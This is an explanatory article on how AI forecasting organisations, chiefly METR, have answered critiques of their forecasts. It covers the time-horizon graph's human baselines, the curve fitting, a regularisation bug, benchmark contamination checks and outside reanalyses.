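# How AI forecasting groups have responded to outside critiques

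## Who makes AI forecasts, and what counts as a response to criticism?

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability, how fast they will improve, and how they will affect work and the economy. A few small nonprofit organisations produce most of the widely cited numbers. They publish mainly on their own websites, blogs and discussion forums, and governments, companies and newspapers then use the numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Language models largely drafted the review, and RAND researchers checked it. Outsiders have still done some of this checking. Economists, statisticians,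 journalists, computer scientists and bloggers have criticised surveys, graphs and simulations, sometimes in great detail, and the forecasters have had to decide how to respond.

### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step work on a computer, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is best known for a graph of the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Donors fund nearly all of METR's work, including the Audacious Project at TED, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and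 a contract with the European AI Office adds a little. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. METR calls its research central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects. It makes this claim on a fundraising page, *Why donate?*, but Sarma and colleagues also list time horizons among the indicators worth monitoring.

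Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it now keeps databases on AI chips, data centres, investment and computing power, tests new models, builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) such as FrontierMath, and models the economic effects of automation. Posts in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, give the writer's views and not necessarily the organisation's, so a staff member who concedes a point there has not conceded it for Epoch. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor, having given about $48 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU's AI Office, the British government and investment firms, and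 seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish from that work. It makes no policy recommendations and keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares.

AI Impacts is older and much smaller. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to *AI Impacts*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Grace still leads it. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and journals, asking when AI will match people and how good or bad the outcome might be. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. Around 2023 AI Impacts named Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grantmaker) and private donors as its supporters. Up to July 2022 it had received a little over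 $450,000 from the fund and $180,000 from Open Philanthropy. The press has used the survey results widely, and Pillay (2024), in TIME magazine, credited Grace with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers think.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it released AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI might overtake human ability within a few years. It also maintains a simulation, the AI Futures Model, and has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that illustrates its recommendation to American policymakers. The project therefore advocates policy, which Epoch declines to do. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. On the funding site Manifund, the project reported 2025 grants of $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. It also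 reported about a million visitors to the AI 2027 website and about 35 tabletop exercises, in which participants, including AI companies and policymakers, play through an AI crisis.

The fifth group, the Forecasting Research Institute, studies forecasters. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records on short-run questions. *About FRI* describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters, forecasts of what would happen under different policies, and adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design or take part in a study together to find out what would change their minds. *Introducing LEAP* describes one panel, which surveys experts about AI at regular intervals. RAND's reviewers used the panel's results alongside the AI Impacts surveys.

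These groups are connected through funding and joint work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported METR, Epoch, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project. Epoch lists METR as a partner on a software benchmark, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a member of METR's technical staff, co-wrote several Epoch newsletters in the summer of 2026. Agreement between two of these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between teams with separate funders and social circles. Sarma and colleagues raise the same worry about forecasters and AI laboratories, whose shared networks and incentives can produce shared errors.

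### Four ways to make a forecast

Three statistical terms recur in all of them: timeline, median and confidence interval. A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI will be able to do all office work by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median is 2040, because the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to be reached by then. The years from 2030 to 2075 hold 80% of the probability, and many people would call that range an 80% confidence interval, though strictly it is a credible interval. A second forecaster could have the same median but put 25% on the years before 2030, which would be a very different forecast for a government planning ahead.

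Strictly speaking, a confidence interval applies to a measurement. It comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would capture the true value in a stated share of cases. METR calculates its intervals by resampling. Its analysts repeatedly draw new sets of results at random from the ones they have, refit the curve each time, and see how much the answer changes. These intervals account for chance in the selection of tasks, but not for the possibility that the whole collection of tasks is unlike ordinary work, which is the concern of much of the criticism of METR.

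The simplest method is *trend extrapolation*, in which the forecaster measures something over several years, fits a curve and extends it. METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years. If it doubled every four months, it would grow to 64 hours. Small disagreements about the slope therefore lead to large disagreements about the date, and the method does not predict sudden jumps or plateaus.

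In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for predictions on 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that just continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

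An *expert survey* collects and combines many people's timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not base both answers on one settled view. Official bodies also rely on estimates gathered by asking people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance,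 and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances into two.

A *simulation model* breaks the question into parts. Its builders pick the quantities they think drive AI progress, such as computing power, the number of researchers and the share of research that AI can take over. They write equations to connect them, give each uncertain quantity a range of values, and run the simulation many times with values from those ranges. The dates at which simulated AI crosses the chosen threshold form the timeline. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, built an influential model of this type in 2020 around estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, and got a median of about 2050. Epoch's GATE, an integrated assessment model, joins a technical model of AI development to a model of the economy. Sarma and colleagues warn that in Cotra's approach a modest change to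 one biological estimate can shift the result by decades. This is a serious weakness in a forecast, but it also makes such a model easy to criticise well, because an outsider can point to the equation or number that drives the result.

A *written scenario* narrates one possible future event by event. The detail helps readers notice consequences that a probability curve leaves out, but it also makes it easy to take the story as the author's best guess. This happened with AI 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote an essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with two of their critics and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It includes the three men's medians at the time of publication for AI that could do virtually everything top humans can, which were 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the year in the scenario's title.

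### What a group can do with a criticism

The simplest response is to *correct an error*. On 3 March 2026, METR noted on its time-horizon page that it had fixed a regularisation mistake that had affected its measurements. Regularisation keeps a statistical fit from following a few unusual data points too closely.

A group can also *redesign the method*, so that later results rest on different tasks, questions, equations or rules. METR did this when it moved to a larger suite of tasks. Epoch AI changed its rules after the FrontierMath affair. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the contributing mathematicians did not know this. In *What is Epoch?*, Epoch admits that it made a mistake in handling the disclosure, and promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them.

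Often the group keeps its number and *explains what the result does not mean*. METR tells readers that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the human times come from people new to the project, the tasks come from a few technical fields, and most real work is messier than a task that a computer can score. AI Impacts published a set of answers about its survey methods in October 2025. Such an explanation may be enough when a newspaper has misread a result. It can also become a habit, while the headline figure keeps circulating without the caveats.

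A group can also *rebut the critic*. METR replies to people who doubt that an exponential curve suits its graph that straight-line and hyperbolic curves fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much less well, and that a curve that levels off makes little sense while growth shows no sign of slowing. A rebuttal may be correct, in which case the group should leave its number unchanged, so these responses do not form a scale from good to bad.

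Last, the group may *not answer*. This is the hardest of the five to establish, because much of the argument happens in places that nobody indexes. For instance, a reader commented under the announcement of the expert panel on AI that the organisers had misreported the answers about slow, moderate and rapid progress. A reply might be further down the thread, in a podcast or in a private email. A claim that a group did not answer can therefore only mean that no public answer has been found.

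### When a critic caused the change

Forecasters revise their work all the time, so a revision that follows a criticism isn't necessarily a response to it. A change counts as a response if the group credits the critic for it. Without that credit, it counts only if it came after the criticism, fixes the specific fault the critic described, and has no better explanation.

When a forecast changes after a critique, the timing alone is little evidence that the critique caused the change, because new models and measurements appear so often. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major new model. The update log on METR's time-horizon page has 17 entries from March 2025 to May 2026, and 15 of them record new models. At that pace, a critique published on almost any day would have been followed by a new measurement within a month or two. If a forecaster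 then changed their median, we couldn't tell from the date whether they were responding to the critique or the new model.

Some changes plainly come from events rather than criticism. METR's description of itself used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably be able to do one day. METR removed the item, explaining in a footnote that "AI systems can now do this." Other changes come from the group's own needs. Any group that measures AI needs longer and harder tasks as the models improve, so METR had reason to enlarge its task suite whether or not critics complained that it was too small. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite.

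The condition about the specific fault rules out more explanations. The release of a new model could not explain why METR fixed a regularisation mistake, which rules out events as the cause of that change. Either an outside critic or METR's own staff could have prompted it, and METR's one-line log entry doesn't show which.

Many forecast revisions combine responses to criticism with other causes. By the time of the joint essay in Asterisk, later in 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. A footnote attributes the shift to "events since then, and improvements to their timelines model". The events were not a response to critics, but some of the improvements might have been, and critics' share of the shift depends on who found the faults and how many years each fix added.

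## How did METR answer critics of the measurements behind its time-horizon graph?

The vertical axis of METR's graph shows how long tasks take people. Most of the serious objections concern where those times came from, or how METR reduced thousands of passes and failures to one number for each AI model.

### How METR computes a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays people who work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it against the clock. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. These timed attempts are called human baselines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the graph with 170 tasks. METR wrote 66 of them, which each take a person 30 seconds or less, so that it could score weak early models. One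 is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from a larger METR collection called HCAST and take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, rated at eight hours each. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human baseline.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model METR fits a curve to the results:

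p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of a task and p is the predicted chance that the model passes it. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure picks the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

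METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.56. Since σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x = ln 4, the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is 12 hours times 0.084, or about one hour. A model with a "12-hour" horizon can therefore fail one in five of the tasks that take a person an hour. The same curve gives a 65% chance of success on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one. With β = 1 and the same h, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

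Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line. In the 2025 paper, this line showed h doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

### The objections

In December 2025, a user called shash42 posted *How to game the METR plot* on the discussion site LessWrong. The best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. METR publishes the topic of each task, and most of those around that length are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. AI companies train for these anyway, so a company could raise its models' horizons without meaning to. The post also showed how much a few tasks can affect a model's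 horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it had passed none of the six tasks between two and four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The post also suggested that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, but two checks contradicted this. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got an exponential trend. Another reader got a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular shape. A sceptic in the thread replied, "I think I'm updating toward the logistic fit not mattering." In response to the complaint about 14 tasks, one of the paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons to be careful with the measure.

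Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* went much further and concluded that the graph "cannot be saved". The AI news site Transformer published the essay in January 2026, after an earlier version appeared on Substack. Transformer had received no comment from METR by then. Witkin took nearly all of his evidence from METR's papers, and most of it concerns the baselines.

METR had only 286 successful attempts for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or roughly three per task, and it recruited the engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks. It also paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, and Witkin considers hourly pay absurd in a study of how long things take. But the bonuses also rewarded speed. Everyone who succeeded earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person earned a further bonus of the full rate times that average. On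 a task that averages four hours, the bonus for finishing first is therefore worth four hours' pay. Taking an extra hour on purpose would lose money for anyone whose chance of finishing first fell by more than 25 percentage points as a result, though it would still pay for someone with no chance of finishing first. Witkin may still be right that the scheme lengthened the times overall, but he has no measurement of the effect.

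Witkin has better evidence on expertise. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave contractors a handful of real problems from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. He concludes that a "five-hour" task may take one hour for the employee an AI would replace.

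Kwa and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same experiment. AI models did worse on those problems than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. The horizon is therefore a fair guide to what AI can do on such problems, if readers take its hours to mean the time a newcomer would need. METR says that its task lengths are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. METR and Witkin agree that an employer who reads "five hours" as five hours of its own staff's time will be badly misled.

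Critics also object that models may have seen some solutions in training, since about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could match 35 of the 46 task families in METR's suite with HCAST's own risk ratings, and found 11 families with public solutions and another ten with public task descriptions. Another objection is that METR's confidence intervals treat each task's human time as exact, so they leave out the error in an average of three people's times.

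### Do the faults bias the trend?

Many readers told Witkin that none of this matters much, because people care about the slope. They are right if the error is uniform. If every task really takes a fifth of the recorded time, every horizon shrinks to a fifth, the line moves down the logarithmic axis and the doubling time stays the same. But at seven months per doubling, a fivefold error still postpones every milestone by about 16 months, and an 18-fold error by about 29.

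Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. He argues that expertise saves little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one, so a proper sample of engineers would compress the scale and flatten the curve. According to Thomas Kwa's METR note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), the human times span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is about 13.3 doublings. If the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks and grow steadily more inflated, reaching fivefold for the longest, the inflation accounts for 2.3 of those doublings. A reported doubling time of seven months would then really be about eight and a half. With 18-fold inflation for the longest tasks, it would be about ten months. Kwa argues that because the range is so wide, errors of this kind would not change the doubling time much. The 18-fold case would lengthen it by almost half, though growth would still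 be exponential and fast.

If anything, the evidence suggests that times were inflated most on the short tasks, where the time lost to reading instructions was worst. METR also repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems from open-source projects, using estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer already familiar with the code. If Witkin were right, these expert times should have produced a slower trend, but the trend was faster, with a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for models from the same year on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the expert estimates are too short mainly for the easiest problems, which take a contractor longer. The expert times are guesses rather than measurements, so this isn't strong evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that using expert times would flatten the trend.

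Other benchmarks have shown similar growth rates but quite different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, for example, found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning problems, using human times estimated by an AI. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin answered that such agreement proves little, because many of these benchmarks, like METR's, use guessed human times, and AI companies train for all of them. Training for the benchmarks could indeed produce a common trend that does not extend to ordinary work, but better human baselines would not fix that problem.

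### METR's answers, January to March 2026

Kwa published the note on limitations on 22 January 2026. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also conceded that top engineers would be faster than METR's baseliners and that the suite was running short of tasks over two hours. Using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise the task lengths by about 25%, and counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would raise them too. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham was worried that most of the longer tasks had no baselines, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. This is Witkin's criticism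 of the trend applied only to the longest tasks, where it is most plausible.

Kwa still defended the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting forecast of a horizon of one working month by about 2030. Baselines are expensive, and METR had deliberately done only the work needed to establish the slope. The note does not cover hourly pay, recruitment through staff networks or public solutions.

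A week later, on 29 January, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks with re-estimated horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a later study of METR's raw data, counts 155 tasks common to both versions, so METR had dropped 15 and added 73. Some old results changed a lot. For example, the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR made the new suite because AI was advancing rapidly and had used up tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less. It adds that the larger suite was already nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed most of it.

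The original headline doubling time was seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on the update, put the new figure for recent models at about three and a half. Much of this fall comes from the choice of period. Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of 143 days, or under five months, on the old tasks when they looked only at models from 2024. The rest reflects new models and new tasks. The larger task suite did not support the idea that a shortage of tasks had exaggerated the trend.

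The new suite arguably had worse baselines. METR had estimated the lengths of about one in eight tasks in the first version and 29% in the second. The estimates were concentrated among the longest tasks, which determine the horizons of the best models. In February a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human times, and was surprised that critics had said so little about it. But *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* had reported that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

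The statistician's remark came in a long exchange under Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Jonas Moss had rebuilt METR's analysis with item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Moss got a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's. But steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and an S-curve that levels off all fitted the 1.1 data about equally well, and they lead to very different forecasts. Moss also charged that METR overstated its 80% horizons roughly tenfold by assuming a task of typical difficulty, when some tasks of any given length are far harder than others. Kwa and the statistician replied that METR fits its curve to every task of a given length, including the hard ones, which therefore already lower it. Moss accepted that this description of METR's method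 had been wrong, refitted the models with older data at Kwa's prompting, and thanked Kwa in the revised post, while METR left its number unchanged.

The correction of 3 March fixed an error in METR's code. In his METR note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on the square of the slope, β, which made every curve too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizon for weak models and raised it for strong ones. When METR removed the penalty, recent horizons fell by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from about 14 and a half hours to just under 12.

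This mistake biased the trend by pushing the early points down and the late points up. The effect was small, because at four months per doubling, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues had tried various strengths of regularisation and found that the trend hardly changed. That finding was reasonable while the best models were still in the middle of the task range, but the mistake began to matter once they reached the end of the range.

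In a note dated 20 March, Barry looked for other choices of that kind. In one experiment on the logistic curve, Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect of a better model, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails some of them, the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the data include no tasks above 30 hours that would pull it down. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% sooner.

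Barry also checked for contamination. About 15% of the tasks in the 1.1 suite are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of its high scores on the five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic, its developer, told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. On this evidence, the public solutions Witkin worried about do not explain the trend, but it remains unclear whether they inflated the estimate for Opus 4.6, a very prominent point on the graph.

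Witkin had also said that the error in the human times would be enormous. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's guesses within a factor of four. Random errors of this size do not cancel out at the extremes, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones that METR happened to overestimate. This inflates the horizons of the models that pass them. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The procedure is shaky, and Barry warned readers not to rely on the numbers.

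| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| With every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The last figure is less than half of METR's and is at the bottom of the published interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. At a four-month doubling time, the noise adjustment alone puts the model about two and a half months further back, and both adjustments together put it back less than five months. Barry found that noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Witkin was therefore right that errors in the baselines can tilt the curve, but the tilt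 Barry found affects only the newest models and comes to a few months, far too little to remove six years of growth.

Barry thought the choice of tasks mattered more than anything in the table, often by a factor of two in either direction. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

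METR gives its critics little acknowledgement. Kwa mentions "various criticisms" but credits only Cunningham, a colleague. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, though, one of the paper's authors thanked shash42, mentioned a plan to write about how people overrate and misread the time horizon, and later edited the comment to say the post was up. The December critique therefore seems to have sped up a note that its author already intended to write. Witkin's essay appeared in the same month as that note, and neither Kwa nor Barry names him. Barry does name Gus Hamilton, who had already fitted one of the alternative curves to METR's data, but does not say who discovered the regularisation mistake. The enlarged suite addressed shash42's complaint about too few tasks, but METR needed longer tasks anyway, and Kwa's note shows that the plan predated the release by at least a week.

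### Outside checks

Kwa had written in January that a flexible curve would suit the data better than the logistic one, but gave four reasons why METR had not used one, including that the suite had too few tasks to support it. In October, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used a flexible curve to reanalyse the 228 tasks and 26 AI models in METR's public data, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a smooth curve whose shape the data determine, and required only that longer tasks never become easier. Barry had also tried splines, with a separate one for each AI model, and they had not beaten the simpler method. Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all the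 models, which needs much less data.

The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult than a typical two-minute one. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look identical on METR's graph. GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, are the most affected, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's intervals. The flat stretch also makes GPT-4's drop from nine minutes to four in the 1.1 update look less alarming, because a small change in the pass rate there produces a large change in the horizon. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

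Nguyen and Fithian's second model adds item-response theory, which gives each task a hidden difficulty that depends on how long it takes humans, its family of similar tasks and a random part of its own. The model also allows for an AI's repeated attempts at a task having similar results. METR's method treats these attempts as independent, in which case they would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data this happened 83% of the time, so eight attempts at one task carry much less information than attempts at eight different tasks. To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian hid one fifth of the task families at a time and used each method to predict the results on them. Both of their models scored better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, though for most individual AI models the difference was too small to be sure of.

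Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. Once rescaled, their measure of each AI's underlying ability tracked METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on its task suite all along, but expressing it as a time. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether AI is improving steadily, but less so for anyone who wants to take the hours literally. The paper thanks Barry and another METR contributor, Jonathan Gabor, for discussions, so METR's openness with its data and staff played some part in the work. But Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are sound and the tasks representative, so their results have no bearing on most of Witkin's essay.

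In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included the previously omitted uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis allows for averages over very few people, failed attempts, and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons were much less stable. Random uncertainty in the human times widened their intervals by only 14%, far less than Witkin had predicted. A systematic error could matter more. If METR's baseliners as a group were as unrepresentative as a single engineer typically is, the horizons would be all too high or all too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person who gives up after six hours shows that the task takes longer than that. Barry's noise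 adjustment lowers the newest models' horizons by a similar amount. Nobody has combined the two corrections, so it isn't clear whether METR's current figures are too high or too low, even by its own definition of a newcomer's hour.

ErnestScribbler identified one possible bias that could change the doubling time but cannot be tested with the public data. Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks. If so, an average baseliner would take longer on the long tasks than METR recorded, and horizons have been growing faster than the graph shows, which is the opposite of what Witkin expected. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

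## Did METR test whether its results carry over to real work?

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that better human baselines would not measure. The tasks come with complete instructions, and a program marks the answers. At work, people often have to find out what someone wants, coordinate with colleagues and produce something that no program can mark. Critics have argued since spring 2025 that success on METR's tasks is poor evidence about such work. METR has run several studies of the question, and many of the results support the critics.

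### The objection

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, psychologist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) praised METR's problems but rejected the vertical axis of its graph. One of the problems, about matching payments across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification and took people almost 24 hours. But METR had also labelled the graph with everyday-sounding examples, such as counting the words in a passage (two minutes) and finding a fact on the web (11 minutes). How long these take depends on the passage and the fact. METR put GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. Marcus and Davis thought that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right.

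They concluded that nobody can use the graph to predict what AI will be able to do. They thought it especially unwarranted to extend the graph to work outside software, because AI companies can't so easily produce checkable training problems there. They blamed METR's blog and tweets more than its paper, which they thought had stated its limits properly. They are right that a horizon depends on the choice of tasks, but it can still rise steadily on those tasks, as METR's did. The objection therefore weakens the hours as a guide to other work more than it weakens the claim that AI was improving fast at software.

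In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho (2025) asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer is that the results depend on which domain is tested. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores that take people a median of 112 seconds, people succeeded about 73% of the time and the best AI a little over 40%. Ho also cited a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, who had applied METR's time-horizon method to chess and found that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days.

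Ho also pointed out that the best model's horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes if the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%, and that extending the curve to 99% gave less than a minute. Ho's last point was that an AI may need context to do a task as ordinary as answering an email, such as an earlier conversation, the owner's calendar and what the owner wants from the exchange. Ho accepted METR's evidence of exponential improvement on software-type tasks and doubted that METR's researchers believed the stronger claim some readers had drawn from it.

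METR addresses reliability in the questions and answers on its time-horizon page. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that it expects the trend to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are. This reply concerns how fast the horizon grows, while Ho's point was about its level. METR also reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and never on another third. A user who learned which tasks were which would face less uncertainty than "50% success" suggests.

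### Messiness scores

METR raised the problem of realism before any of these critics did. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues listed ways their tasks differed from real ones. For example, a program graded every task, no other agents took part, and few tasks penalized a single mistake. They expanded the list into 16 "messiness" factors and counted how many applied to each task of a minute or more. AI models did worse on the messier tasks.

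Witkin thought METR should have made this its main result, because no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. The figure is less damning than it looks, partly because it covers models only up to early 2025 and was ten months old when Witkin's essay appeared. It also averages over tasks of very different lengths, so it is hard to compare with a 50% horizon. Witkin does not mention that Kwa and colleagues also compared the two halves over time and found no sign of slower progress or a plateau on the messier one.

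The critics were right about how messiness affects the level of ability, and METR had some evidence for its trend. That evidence has an obvious gap, because even the messiest tasks in the suite had answers that a program could score. Marcus and Davis pointed out that language models had trouble with counting words, a tidy task that computers have done for decades. This is a fair counterexample to any claim that messiness explains which tasks are hard for AI, though METR only needed messier tasks to be harder on average.

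### Other domains

Kwa broadly agreed with Ho about domains in the EA Forum comments, and had been comparing domains since the paper came out. Another commenter expected AI to improve more slowly on benchmarks that closely track economic value. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but AI would improve on them at a similar rate.

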